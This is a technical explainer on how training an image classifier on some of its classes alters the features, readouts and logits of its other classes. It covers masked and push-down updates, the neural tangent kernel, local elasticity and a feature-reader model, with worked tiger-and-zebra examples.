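# How training a classifier on some of its classes changes the features its other classes use

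## What the classes of a classifier share, and what a targeted update is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "truck". Most current ones are neural networks, which get their parameters from training on labelled pictures. Engineers often train a finished classifier further on only some of its classes. They may want it to handle sketches but have sketches of only half the classes, or they may want to add new classes or make the network stop recognising one. The target classes are those whose loss the engineers intend to change, and the non-target classes are the others that the network has already learned.

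All the class scores come from one internal computation, so training on the target classes can also change how the network processes a picture from a non-target class. Collateral change here means any such change, whether in the network's internal features, the weights applied to them or the resulting scores.

### From a picture to a score

Most of a classifier's layers form the feature extractor, which turns pixels into a list of numbers, the activation vector. A feature is a pattern in the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of these vectors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, mention curve detectors and floppy-ear detectors as examples from vision. The pattern may be a very complicated function of the pixels; only the step from features to activations is linear. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*,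 write that step as

a(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) φᵢ

where fᵢ(x) measures how strongly pattern i is present in picture x, and the feature vector φᵢ sets the direction and the strength with which the layer represents it. If φᵢ doubles in length, the same amount of fur leaves twice the mark on the activations. The linear picture is a working assumption, and Masip and colleagues concede that some features, such as days of the week, seem to need more than one direction.

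Each class k has its own weight vector wₖ, its readout. The inner product of readout and activation vector gives the class's logit, zₖ = wₖ · a(x), and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. How far a logit depends on feature i is then just wₖ · φᵢ. Take a classifier with four classes and four features, where dog and cat are the target classes. In this invented example, each number is the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the logit:

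| Class | fur | floppy ear | bushy tail | wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (target) | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| cat (target) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| fox | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| truck | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A picture with one unit of fur and one unit of floppy ear gets logits of 3 for dog, 1 for cat, 0 for fox and −1 for truck.

A feature is shared if the scores of both target and non-target classes depend on it. Fur is shared even between the dog and truck classes, because it counts as evidence against a truck and so the truck score depends on it too. The wheel feature is not shared, because only the truck score depends on it.

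So far every feature has had its own dimension. Networks may represent many more features than a layer has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Four directions cannot all be at right angles to each other in three dimensions. If they are spread as evenly as possible, like lines from the centre of a tetrahedron to its corners, each pair of unit vectors has an inner product of −1/3, so one unit of fur also registers as minus a third of a unit of wheel. This interference does little harm when features are sparse (each absent from most pictures), because two overlapping features then seldom appear together and a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of noise. Masip and colleagues measure how cleanly a layer represents a feature by its allocated capacity, (φᵢ · φᵢ)² divided by the sum of (φᵢ · φⱼ)² over all features j, including i itself. This is 1 for a feature at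 right angles to all the others and 3/4 for each of the four in the tetrahedron. Superposition gives classes a second way to be connected, since two classes may depend on overlapping directions even when their pictures have no pattern in common.

### What a gradient step does

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). For the dog picture it gives 0.83 for dog, 0.11 for cat, 0.04 for fox and 0.02 for truck. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, here about 0.19, and it approaches zero as that probability approaches 1.

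A gradient step computes how the loss changes with each parameter, then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation runs backwards from the loss to the logits, then to the readouts and the activation vector, and then into the feature extractor. The label's logit receives an upward push of one minus its probability, and every other logit in the softmax receives a downward push equal to its own probability. Each readout then moves along the picture's activation vector in proportion to its logit's push, as the formula for a linear classifier in *Delete and Retain* (2025) shows. The pushes alone do not determine the final change in a logit, because the readout and the features beneath it move in the same step.

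### Three designs of targeted update

A targeted update is a gradient step computed from the loss on the target classes only. Its effect on the other classes depends a good deal on which logits enter the softmax and on whether the step lowers or raises the loss. These are the pushes that the dog picture produces under three designs:

| Update | dog | cat | fox | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-logit | +0.17 | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
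| masked | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| push-down | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.04 | +0.02 |

In the all-logit update, the training pictures show only dogs and cats, but the softmax still covers all four classes. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey of classifiers that learn their classes in stages, points out that errors then flow back from every output, including outputs for classes missing from the current data. Every picture pushes the fox and truck logits down, and none pushes them up, because no picture is labeled fox or truck. For this picture, the push is stronger on fox than on truck because the network gives fox a higher probability.

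The masked update uses the same pictures but removes the non-target logits from the softmax by adding a mask that drives their probabilities to zero. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) masks every class missing from the current mini-batch, so training on that batch leaves those classes' weight vectors unchanged. It removes the mask at test time, when the labels are unknown.

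Masking protects the readouts of fox and truck but not the features they read, because the errors on dog and cat still propagate back into the extractor and can change how it represents fur. Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2021), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, write the gradient at the activation vector as a sum of readouts, each weighted by its logit's error. The mask removes the excluded classes from this sum, but the remaining terms can still point along a shared feature. A masked loss also does not compare the dog logit with the fox logit. If changes in the features raise the dog and cat logits by the same amount, the loss stays the same and training does not correct the drift.

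A push-down update lowers a target output, usually because someone wants the network to forget a class. Suppose dog is now the only target, so that cat joins the non-target classes. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which raises the cross-entropy loss instead of lowering it and so reverses every sign in the all-logit row. *SIEVE* (2026), a method for removing knowledge from models that handle both images and text, derives this for word tokens, and the same formula holds for classes. The non-target logits receive an upward push, which is largest for the class that was already the runner-up. As *CE-U* (2025) explains, the push is inconveniently small when the network is confident and grows as confidence falls. When the probability of dog is 0.99, its logit receives a downward push of 0.01, and when the probability is 0.5, the push is 0.5.

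### Three ways to lose a fox

Before any update, a fox picture with one unit of fur and one of bushy tail has logits of 0 for dog, 1 for cat, 3 for fox and −1 for truck. After a targeted update, the network may classify it as something else. A change in the features, the readout or the general level of the scores could cause this.

The features may have degraded. In the terms of Masip and colleagues, the bushy-tail vector can fade (shrink), or it can rotate towards another feature's vector and overlap with it. If it vanishes, the fox picture produces the same activation vector as a cat picture, and no later computation can distinguish them. Partial fading is less serious. It reduces allocated capacity only where features overlap, because elsewhere a larger readout weight can make up for the weaker signal.

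In readout misalignment, the feature is still present but the old readout no longer extracts it correctly. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) illustrates this with a permutation of the features. Suppose bushy tail and floppy ear swap places in the activation vector. The old readouts now give the fox picture the logits that belonged to the dog picture, 3 for dog and 0 for fox, although the network has lost no information about foxes. Refitting the readouts would completely correct the error in this example. Masip and colleagues caution that refitting may not be enough in a crowded layer, where rearranging the features can increase the interference between them.

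Logit bias is a shift that raises the scores of all target classes relative to all non-target classes. Add 3 to the logits of dog and cat, and the fox picture scores 3, 4, 3 and −1, so the answer is "cat". Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, separate this fault from the others by splitting the softmax into two factors:

p(fox) = p(non-target) × p(fox, given non-target)

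The shift lowers the first factor from 0.85 to 0.21 and leaves the second at 0.98. The network still separates foxes from trucks as well as before, but it now assigns the picture to the wrong group. Adding a constant to every non-target logit, which Mai and colleagues call calibration, would correct this error.

### Telling the faults apart

Accuracy over all classes, measured on non-target pictures, can fall under any of these faults, so a drop doesn't identify which one occurred. Accuracy among the non-target classes uses the same pictures but ignores the target logits when picking the highest, so a shift between the groups doesn't affect it. The survey *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a similar contrast with handwritten digits, where a network may have to choose among all ten digits, or only between zero and one when the answer is known to be one of the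 two. Choosing among fewer classes is easier, so the fair comparison for the restricted accuracy is with its own value before the update.

Restricted accuracy can stay high even when a feature has disappeared. In the example, if the network loses the bushy tail feature, it confuses foxes with cats but still separates foxes from trucks perfectly by fur and wheels. So when restricted accuracy holds while overall accuracy collapses, the cause is not necessarily logit bias. Ruling out a lost feature requires testing the features themselves on all the classes.

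The nearest-class-mean test evaluates features without using the readouts, so neither readout misalignment nor logit bias can affect the score. Mai and colleagues use the updated extractor to compute an average feature vector for each class from held-out pictures, then assign each test picture to the class with the closest average. They use the test only as a diagnostic because it requires labelled pictures of the non-target classes, which the person doing the fine-tuning often lacks. The test also weighs every direction in feature space equally, so large irrelevant variation between pictures can hide a small but useful difference between classes.

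A newly trained linear probe avoids that weakness. The experimenter freezes the extractor and trains new readouts on its output, which can give more weight to faint directions. *Probing Representation Forgetting* defines representation forgetting as the drop in the probe's accuracy after an update. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) call that drop deep forgetting and the drop in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting. If the probe's accuracy holds steady while the network's own accuracy among the non-target classes falls, the old readouts no longer fit the features.

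The probe's score also depends on its training data. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) trains the probe on data from all training stages together, so that the score reflects the features rather than a decision boundary that shifts between stages. A probe trained only on foxes and trucks would not detect the loss of the tail feature, and restricted accuracy doesn't detect it either.

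Even a good probe reveals little about how strongly a network represents a feature. If a feature's strength halves, the new readouts can double their weights on it and keep the same accuracy. The network's own outputs may not reveal such changes either. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that a model can match another model's outputs on every picture in a dataset while its features differ. In the simplest case, every activation is doubled and every readout is halved. Amplification is an increase in the strength with which the network represents a feature, and suppression is a decrease. A claim of either requires measuring the feature vector itself, which is possible only where researchers know or can estimate the feature's direction.

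## How one gradient step reaches the other classes

The gradients from one training image at the logits add up at the activation vector, and the resulting update can change the score of a class absent from the training data. A short calculation shows which features grow in this step and which shrink.

### The step on the activation vector

Write h for the activation vector of the training picture and t for the class on its label. The gradient at h is the sum of the readouts wₖ, each weighted by its logit's error. That error is the softmax probability minus the label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), as *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) derives in a short appendix. A step of size η (the learning rate) against the gradient then changes the activation vector by

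Δh = η (wₜ − Σₖ pₖ wₖ)

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, split this into a "pull" towards the label's readout and a "push" away from the others. Training changes h only indirectly, by updating the parameters of the feature extractor that produces it. Treating h as free to move is a simplification that theorists call the layer-peeled model, and the analysis below will need to include the extractor again.

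Suppose for now that each feature has its own axis in h. The formula then gives a condition for each feature separately: the step raises a feature only if the target's weight on it exceeds the probability-weighted average weight over all classes in the softmax. A positive weight is not enough. (If features overlap, the same comparison applies to wₖ · φᵢ, the effect of feature i on each logit.)

It helps to take the label out of the average. Let r be the average readout of the rival classes, each weighted by its share of the probability that the label has not yet won. Then

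Δh = η (1 − pₜ)(wₜ − r)

The factor 1 − pₜ scales the step, which shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the target. The difference wₜ − r sets the direction. Classes to which the network assigns almost no probability contribute almost nothing to r. If one other class has most of the remaining probability, r is close to that class's readout. The step then barely changes a feature that has equal weight in both readouts, even if the feature is good evidence for the target, because it doesn't help distinguish the two classes.

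### A tiger photo and the zebra class

Take an invented classifier with two features, stripes and hooves, and three classes. The readouts are (2, 0) for tiger, (2, 2) for zebra and (0, 2) for horse. Tiger and horse are the target classes, and zebra is a non-target class. The training picture is a tiger with h = (1, 0), which gives logits of 2, 2 and 0, so the network cannot decide between tiger and zebra. The learning rate is 0.1. With the readouts held fixed for the moment, the step has these effects on the tiger photo:

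| Logits in the softmax | p(tiger) | p(zebra) | p(horse) | change in (stripes, hooves) | change in zebra logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | (+0.013, −0.106) | −0.187 |
| tiger and horse only | 0.881 | – | 0.119 | (+0.024, −0.024) | 0 |

The photo in the first row contains only stripes, but the step barely increases the stripes feature, because tiger and zebra both have a weight of 2 on it and zebra has 88% of the rivals' probability. The step mostly reduces the hooves feature, although the photo contains no hooves, because tiger's weight on it is 0 and the average over the three classes is 1.06. Zebra depends on both features, so it gains a little from the change in stripes and loses much more from the change in hooves.

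The second row shows the masked update. With zebra left out of the comparison, the only competing class is horse, which gives stripes no weight, so the push on stripes nearly doubles. The push on hooves falls by more than three quarters. The zebra logit does not change, but only because one feature rose by as much as the other fell and zebra happens to weigh them equally. If the zebra readout had been (2, 3), the same masked update would have lowered its logit by 0.024.

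Under the same condition, a step can also weaken a feature that supports the target class. With tiger's weight on stripes lowered from 2 to 1.5 and all three logits restored, the network gives zebra a probability of 0.57 and tiger 0.35. The average weight on stripes is then 1.67, which is above tiger's 1.5. A step on a correctly labelled tiger photo therefore weakens stripes on that photo by 0.017, even though they are its only evidence for a tiger.

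This analysis covers one gradient step on one picture. Over a whole dataset, features that occur together can change the balance. A push-down update reverses the sign of every change in the table.

### From one picture to another

Someone who cares about zebras wants to know what happens to photos of zebras, and the network took no step on any of those. The change has to travel through the parameters. Mai and colleagues work this out for the simplest possible extractor, a single linear layer h = Ux, where x is the input to the layer. A step on picture x changes the matrix U by η g xᵀ, where g stands for wₜ − Σₖ pₖ wₖ. For any other picture x′, the activation vector h′ = Ux′ then changes by

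Δh′ = η (x · x′) g

With a mini-batch of several pictures, the change is the average of such terms. Each training picture moves every other picture in the training picture's direction g, and the inner product of their two inputs determines how far. If the inputs come out of a ReLU (a unit that replaces negative values with zero), they have no negative entries, so the inner product can't be negative and no picture moves in the opposite direction.

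Mai and colleagues illustrate this with four classes of points in a plane. They train a small network on all four, shift the points to imitate a new style of picture, and then fine-tune on two of the classes. The features of each missing class follow those of the nearest fine-tuned class, and the four classes stay distinguishable. They offer this as a preliminary explanation of why fine-tuning on some classes might help the rest. The explanation assumes that the new style affects similar classes in similar ways, so that the correction learned on one suits the other. The formula does not guarantee this, because it does not include the label of x′, so a zebra photo gets the tiger's correction whether or not it fits.

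In the example it doesn't fit well. Let the tiger photo have x · x = 1, so that its own activation vector moves exactly as in the table above. Let a zebra photo have x · x′ = 0.6 and h′ = (1, 1). After one all-logit step on the tiger, the zebra photo's features have moved by 0.6 times the tiger's change, which is (+0.008, −0.064). The readouts have moved too, each along the tiger's activation vector. The logits of the zebra photo change like this:

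| Class | before | through the features | through the readout | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 2 | +0.015 | +0.053 | 2.07 |
| zebra | 4 | −0.112 | −0.047 | 3.84 |
| horse | 2 | −0.128 | −0.006 | 1.87 |

More than two thirds of zebra's loss comes through the features, but the logits look much as they would under a plain bias towards tiger. Zebra's lead over tiger shrinks from 2 to 1.77, while its lead over horse hardly moves (from 2 to 1.97) because zebra and horse both depend on the hooves feature that faded. Someone who saw only the logits could easily attribute the whole loss to the readouts.

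With the mask, the same zebra photo's zebra logit stays at 4, but its features still change. Its stripes feature rises by 0.014, its hooves feature falls by 0.014, and its tiger logit rises by 0.04.

The step pushes the readout of every class except the label in exactly the same direction, away from h, and only the distance differs. When Mai and colleagues fine-tuned a real network on half the classes of ImageNet-S, a set of sketches, the readouts of the missing classes moved in very similar directions. As the network's errors shrink, the step's effect on another picture's loss shrinks faster than the step itself. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) shows that the readout part of this effect contains a product of two prediction errors, one for each picture. If the network halves its error on both, that product falls to about a quarter.

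### The neural tangent kernel

A real extractor has many layers, and a single inner product can't describe it. The same reasoning still works if the step is small enough. Let J(x) be the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every parameter, for picture x. A gradient step on x changes the parameters by η J(x)ᵀ(e − p), where p is the vector of probabilities and e has a 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. To first order, the logits of another picture x′ then change by

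Δz(x′) ≈ η K(x′, x)(e − p), with K(x′, x) = J(x′) J(x)ᵀ

The matrix K is the empirical neural tangent kernel. It has one row and one column per class, and each entry gives how much pushing one logit of x changes one logit of x′. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, describes K as capturing how an update on one example propagates through parameter space to the logits of another.

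For the linear layer above, with the readouts as the rows of a matrix W and the identity matrix I, the kernel is

K(x′, x) = (h · h′) I + (x · x′) W Wᵀ

The first term comes from the path through the readouts, where changing one logit affects only the same logit of the other picture. The second comes from the path through the features. Its entries are inner products between readouts, so two classes are coupled when they both put weight on the same feature. *Rational ANOVA Networks* (2026) splits its kernel in the same way, into one part for the last layer and one for all the layers below it.

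The kernel also shows where the 0.112 drop in the zebra logit through the features comes from. The upward push on tiger alone would have raised the zebra logit by 0.128, because the two classes share stripes. The downward push on zebra's own logit lowers it by 0.225, and the push on horse lowers it by another 0.015. The zebra logit falls overall only because the softmax includes zebra as a wrong answer, and the mask removes that term.

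Converting changes in logits to changes in log-probabilities requires one more factor, A. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the full product the AKG decomposition. G is the prediction gap, p − e, and K is the kernel, which measures how similar the two examples are to the network. A is a normalisation that subtracts the probability-weighted average of the logit changes, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the same decomposition to follow an image classifier's prediction on a fixed baseline image while the classifier trains on other images. For the zebra photo, the logit of zebra falls by 0.159, but the logarithm of its probability falls by only about 0.027. An experimenter who records probabilities may therefore see very little of a change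 that is clear in the logits.

### Local elasticity

Whether real networks behave like this is a matter for measurement. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, ask how much one step on x changes the prediction for x′, relative to the change for x itself:

S(x, x′) = |change in prediction at x′| / |change in prediction at x|

They call a classifier locally elastic if this ratio is large for similar inputs and falls off gradually as the inputs grow less alike.

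He and Su's cleanest experiments use points in three dimensions. In one, the two classes lie on closed curves that wind around each other, and in the other they lie on nested folded walls. During training, He and Su measured the ratio S for pairs of points, along with the distance between the points along the curve or surface. In ReLU networks, the correlation between distance and S was −0.97 on the curves and −0.92 on the walls. In linear networks of the same size, it was −0.48 and −0.14. Both points in each pair belonged to the same class, so these results show that influence fades with distance within a class, but not how training on one class affects another.

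They explain the difference through the ratio, which for a linear network is (x · x′ + 1)/(x · x + 1). This depends on the inner product in much the same way as the formula of Mai and colleagues. For a wide two-layer ReLU network with random weights, they derive the same expression multiplied by the fraction of neurons active for x that are also active for x′. The fraction appears because a step on x changes a neuron's incoming weights only if x activates that neuron.

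Suppose that in the tiger and zebra example the layer ends in ReLUs and the hooves neuron is off for the tiger photo. No gradient passes through that neuron, so the step doesn't change its output on any picture. The zebra photo's hooves activation stays the same, and its stripes activation rises slightly. The feature changes now raise the zebra logit by 0.015 instead of lowering it by 0.112, and only the readout change still lowers it, by 0.047. Much of the harm in the linear version therefore came from changing a feature that was absent from the training picture.

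He and Su also tried to recover classes from how influence spreads. They gave two handwritten digits, such as 5 and 8, the same label and trained a network to separate them from other digits. After each step on a 5 or an 8, they recorded how the predictions for all the other 5s and 8s changed, then sorted the pictures into two groups by these changes. Because 5 and 8 shared a label, any grouping had to come from the features. The groups matched the true digits for 75.9% of pictures, compared with 50.4% for ordinary clustering of the pixels and 50% by chance. This was one of the better results. The same measure reached only 50.3% on 3 and 5, and with cross-entropy instead of squared error it was near chance on most pairs. When the network started from random weights instead of weights already trained on the task, the result for 5 and 8 dropped to 50.9%, which suggests that the pattern of influence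 depends on what the network has learned.

The test closest to a working classifier gave results that are at best mixed. He and Su used ResNet-152, a deep network trained on the thousand classes of the ImageNet photo collection. They took single gradient steps on photos of 50 tabby cats and measured how the predictions changed for 25 tiger cats (a class of striped domestic cats) and 25 warplanes. The tiger cats' predictions changed significantly more (p = 0.0007). In one example, the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, was 0.03 for a tiger cat and 0.002 for a warplane, even though the warplane was nearer to the tabby in raw pixels. But the average of their relative measure, which divides this change by the change in the tabby's own prediction, was higher for warplanes (6.6) than for tiger cats (4.4). He and Su don't explain the conflict,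 but it might arise because an average of ratios gives a lot of weight to steps that hardly changed the tabby's own prediction.

In *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) found that the original ratio works poorly for classifiers in general. They trained a ResNet-18 on the three classes it handled best in each of several picture sets, including plane, car and ship from CIFAR-10. At intervals they computed trial steps on 20 training pictures per class, and they repeated the procedure five times. A ratio of KL divergences separated pictures of the same class from pictures of other classes, which the original ratio, applied to the probabilities, did not. Influence within a class stayed roughly constant through training, while influence between classes was lower and kept falling. If that holds more widely, a targeted update disturbs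 the other classes less in a well-trained classifier than it would have early in training. However, the three classes in each set were easy to separate, and more similar classes, such as foxes and dogs, might behave differently.

Su (2021), in *Neurashed*, measured changes in logits instead of probabilities, which avoids the masking effect of the softmax. He used VGG-19, another network trained on ImageNet, and 120 pictures from each of three classes. Steps on leopards changed the logits of tigers more than those of brown bears. He explains this with a simplified model in which each picture activates a pathway of features and training strengthens every feature on it, so a leopard photo also strengthens much of the tiger's pathway. The softmax gradient does not support this explanation, because it strengthens an active feature only when the label's weight on it exceeds the average across the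 classes. For a leopard photo, the tiger class may be a strong rival whose weight on a shared feature prevents that feature from being strengthened. The measurement can't show whether this happens, because it records the size of the change in the logits and not its sign.

A large change in the tiger's score could help or harm, so the sign of the change matters. Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2026) keep the sign in *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification*. To first order, a step on x changes the loss on another picture by −η times the inner product of the two loss gradients, so the step helps when the gradients are aligned. On breast ultrasound images, synthetic pictures of malignant tumours had positive influence on real malignant cases and negative influence on benign ones. This pattern is almost inevitable with two classes. In logistic regression,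 each gradient is the prediction error times the input, and the errors have opposite signs for opposite labels. The influence across classes is therefore negative whenever x · x′ is positive, even if the features never change, so a negative influence on another class does not prove that a shared feature was damaged.

### Where a first-order account stops holding

The calculations above omit terms of order η² and higher. *Early learning in large residual networks* (2026) points out that these terms appear after a single step, when the weights are still linear in the learning rate but the output is not. This happens even in the two-layer example, because the step changes both the readout and the features, and the logit is their product.

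The effect depends on the step size η. At η = 0.1, the first-order formula gives a fall of 0.027 in the log-probability of zebra on the zebra photo, and an exact calculation gives 0.030. At η = 1, the formula gives 0.27, but the exact fall is 0.72. This larger step lowers the probability of zebra from 0.79 to 0.38, and the network classifies the photo as a tiger.

In a ReLU network, a step can also switch neurons on or off, which changes the path that later gradients take. He and Su ignore this effect, citing a result that only a vanishing fraction of neurons switch in very wide networks with random weights. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Score-based Generative Models* (2026), a theoretical study of networks that generate data, keeps the error as a separate "nonlinear remainder" beside the kernel term. Classifiers fine-tuned in practice have finite width and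 weights far from random, so the wide-network result does not guarantee that the remainder is small.

The formula can also fail if the optimiser changes the step. The kernel assumes plain gradient descent, where the step follows the gradient exactly. Adam, a popular alternative, rescales the step separately for each parameter. This changes the inner products between pictures, so Kim and colleagues replace the training picture's gradient with Adam's version. Mai and colleagues compared six optimisers on pictures of household and office objects. Gradient descent with momentum gave good results across a wide range of learning rates, but the adaptive methods did so only when the learning rate and weight decay were small enough. Batch normalisation, a common component, is a further complication because it rescales activations using statistics of the whole mini-batch. Dan and colleagues removed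 it from their network so that they could define a step on a single picture.

The larger difficulty is that a training run has thousands of steps. One could add up the first-order changes from these steps if K stayed constant, as it does in theories of infinitely wide networks. *Rational ANOVA Networks* makes the weaker assumption that the relative strength of influence between pictures stays about the same over short stretches of training. Ren reports this kind of stability between handwritten digits. Dan and colleagues measured falling influence between classes, which is evidence against the assumption over longer stretches.

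Even with a constant kernel, the pushes would change, because each step alters the probabilities. One all-logit step on the tiger photo lowers the probability of zebra on that photo from 0.47 to 0.40. Zebra then counts for less in the average that tiger is compared with, so a second step raises stripes by more than the first did (0.015 instead of 0.013).

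## When a shared feature is amplified and when it is suppressed

A single training step on a tiger photo can strengthen or weaken the stripes feature, depending on how the tiger readout compares with the readouts of other classes. A training run averages these steps over many pictures, so its effect on a feature also depends on how often the feature appears, which features appear with it and how well it predicts the labels. Masip and colleagues derive the average step for each feature in a small model they call the feature-reader model.

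### The feature-reader model

The model takes the feature activations f(x) as its input, collects the feature vectors φᵢ as the columns of a matrix Φ, and has a single readout w:

ŷ(x) = wᵀ Φ f(x)

This is the single linear layer of Mai and colleagues, with the features themselves as the input. Training has two stages. In the simplest version, the network learns the non-target classes with one readout and then the target classes with a fresh one, and both stages train the same Φ. The loss is half the squared difference between the prediction ŷ and the label y, a number that can be positive or negative. Three quantities determine what the second stage does to a feature:

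| Quantity | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| co-activation Cᵢⱼ (Σᵢⱼ in the paper) | average of fᵢ(x) fⱼ(x) | how often and how strongly features i and j are active on the same pictures |
| contribution βᵢ | average of y(x) fᵢ(x) | how well feature i predicts the label |
| alignment γᵢ | w · φᵢ | how much one unit of feature i adds to the prediction |

The averages run over the target pictures only. Masip and colleagues prove (their Theorem 3.3) that one gradient step changes the feature vector on average by

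Δφᵢ = η (βᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼ Cᵢⱼ) w

The contribution βᵢ measures how strongly the label correlates with the feature. The sum over j equals the average of ŷ(x) fᵢ(x), so it measures how strongly the current prediction correlates with the feature. The bracket is the difference between the two, which we call the shortfall. If predictions tend to be too low when the feature is active, the shortfall is positive and the feature vector moves towards the readout; if they tend to be too high, it moves away. In the same step, the readout changes by η times the sum of all feature vectors, each weighted by its shortfall.

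Because of the co-activation term, a training step can leave a feature unchanged even when it is an excellent predictor. Suppose whiskers appear in exactly the same pictures as stripes, and the readout already gets the labels right from stripes alone. The whisker feature then has a large β but no shortfall, so the step doesn't change it.

### Four roles for a feature

The push on φᵢ always lies along w, so any part of φᵢ at right angles to w stays the same. To first order, the squared length of φᵢ changes by 2η times the shortfall times the alignment γᵢ. The feature therefore grows if its shortfall and alignment have the same sign and shrinks if they have opposite signs. When both are negative, the push is away from the readout, and it lengthens the feature because the feature already points away.

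A calculation with a single feature of length 1 makes the consequences concrete. Let Cᵢᵢ = 1 whenever the feature is active, and let training proceed in very small steps until the loss stops falling. The squared length of the feature minus the squared weight of the readout then stays constant, which gives these lengths:

| Feature on the target pictures | fresh readout (starts at 0.1) | reused readout (starts at 0.9) |
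|---|---|---|
| inactive | stays at 1 | stays at 1 |
| active, same role (β = 1) | grows to 1.27 | grows to 1.05 |
| active, opposite role (β = −1) | dips to 0.995, then grows to 1.27 | falls to 0.44, then grows to 1.05 |
| active, uninformative (β = 0) | falls to 0.995 | falls to 0.44 and stays there |

For an inactive feature, every term in the bracket is zero, so training leaves its vector unchanged. Masip and colleagues call this the best case, in which the target pictures and the earlier ones have no active features in common. Other vectors can still rotate towards the inactive feature and reduce its allocated capacity, and a readout that moves along an overlapping vector will read the inactive feature differently.

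A feature with the same role grows only while the prediction falls short of the labels. A fresh readout starts with almost no weight, so training increases both the readout and the feature until their product fits the labels. If the readout already fits, neither changes. Growth in the feature can cause errors because the earlier stage's readout keeps its old weight but now receives 1.27 units instead of 1. Masip and colleagues saw this kind of misreading in simulations where the features remained almost perfectly readable.

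Opposite roles are a danger when the second stage reuses the earlier readout, whose large weight pulls the feature down to 0.44 before the readout changes sign. With a fresh readout, reversing the sign of every label and of the readout's starting weights gives exactly the same changes to the features. Opposite roles should then lengthen features about as much as matching ones, and in the simulations they did. Opposite roles have been described as the worst case because a reversed β makes the shortfall large, but the earlier stage's β does not appear in the formula. A conflict can therefore matter only through what the earlier stage left in the feature vectors and readouts.

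The uninformative feature ends up the most suppressed. Its readout falls to zero, after which the loss no longer depends on the feature's length, so no gradient restores the length it lost. Masip and colleagues make the same point in a remark on their theorem, and in their simulations uninformative features caused slightly more forgetting than reversed ones.

### One readout per class

An ordinary classifier keeps one readout for each class through both stages, which is closer to the table's right-hand column. In an appendix, Masip and colleagues extend the theorem to this setting (Proposition C.1). The target pictures have a label of zero for every non-target class, so every feature has β = 0 for every non-target readout. Write z_c for the logit of class c and ⟨…⟩ for an average over the target pictures. The feature vector then changes by

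Δφᵢ = η Σ(target c) (β_{i,c} − ⟨z_c fᵢ⟩) w_c − η Σ(non-target c) ⟨z_c fᵢ⟩ w_c

The first sum is the result of the earlier theorem, with one term for each target class. Masip and colleagues call the second sum suppression, because it pushes active features away from the readouts of the old classes. With squared error, that name is accurate only when the non-target logit tends to be positive while the feature is active. If the logit is negative, training raises it towards zero, and the same term pulls the feature towards the non-target readout.

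Cross-entropy loss removes that exception. In Proposition C.2 the probability p_c takes the place of the logit:

Δφᵢ = η Σ(target c) (β_{i,c} − ⟨p_c fᵢ⟩) w_c − η Σ(non-target c) ⟨p_c fᵢ⟩ w_c

The equation is the formula for a single picture, wₜ − Σₖ pₖ wₖ, multiplied by the feature's activation and averaged over the target pictures. Because a probability can't be negative, the push is always away from the non-target readout.

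Because of the weighting by p_c, the target pictures that the network confuses with a non-target class account for most of the push. A tiger photo with a zebra probability of 0.47 pushes stripes away from the zebra readout 47 times as hard as one with a probability of 0.01. Masip and colleagues infer that cross-entropy may cause milder forgetting than squared error if the network separates the classes well and stays confident on the target pictures. A mask removes the second sum but leaves the first.

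Because the labels are 0 or 1 and activations are never negative, β can't be negative, so no feature in a classifier has an "opposite role" in the theorem's literal sense. The nearest equivalent is a feature for which ⟨p_c fᵢ⟩ exceeds β_{i,c}, which happens when the network assigns too high a probability to class c on pictures that contain the feature.

The earlier tiger photo shows how length and direction can part company. Its readouts were (2, 0) for tiger, (0, 2) for horse and (2, 2) for zebra. In the feature-reader model the stripes vector starts at (1, 0) and the hooves vector at (0, 1), and the same all-logit step changes the stripes vector like this:

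| Class | push on its logit | change in the stripes vector |
|---|---|---|
| tiger (target) | +0.53 | (+0.106, 0) |
| horse (target) | −0.06 | (0, −0.013) |
| zebra (non-target) | −0.47 | (−0.094, −0.094) |
| all three, before rounding | | (+0.013, −0.106) |

As before, the tiger and zebra terms nearly cancel along the first axis. The stripes vector still gets 1.8% longer, because it also turns about six degrees away from the hooves vector. Stripes is therefore amplified if we measure by length, but one unit of it now adds only 1.81 to the zebra logit instead of 2, because the new component of −0.106 lowers that logit.

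The earlier calculation for this photo treated each feature as a fixed axis, so it counted the −0.106 as a loss of hooves. In the feature-reader model, the hooves vector doesn't move, because the photo contains no hooves. Instead, the stripes vector gains a negative overlap with the hooves vector, which lowers the allocated capacity of hooves from 1 to 0.99. Both descriptions give the same activation vector for this photo, but they define a feature differently, so a researcher has to choose a definition before measuring amplification or suppression.

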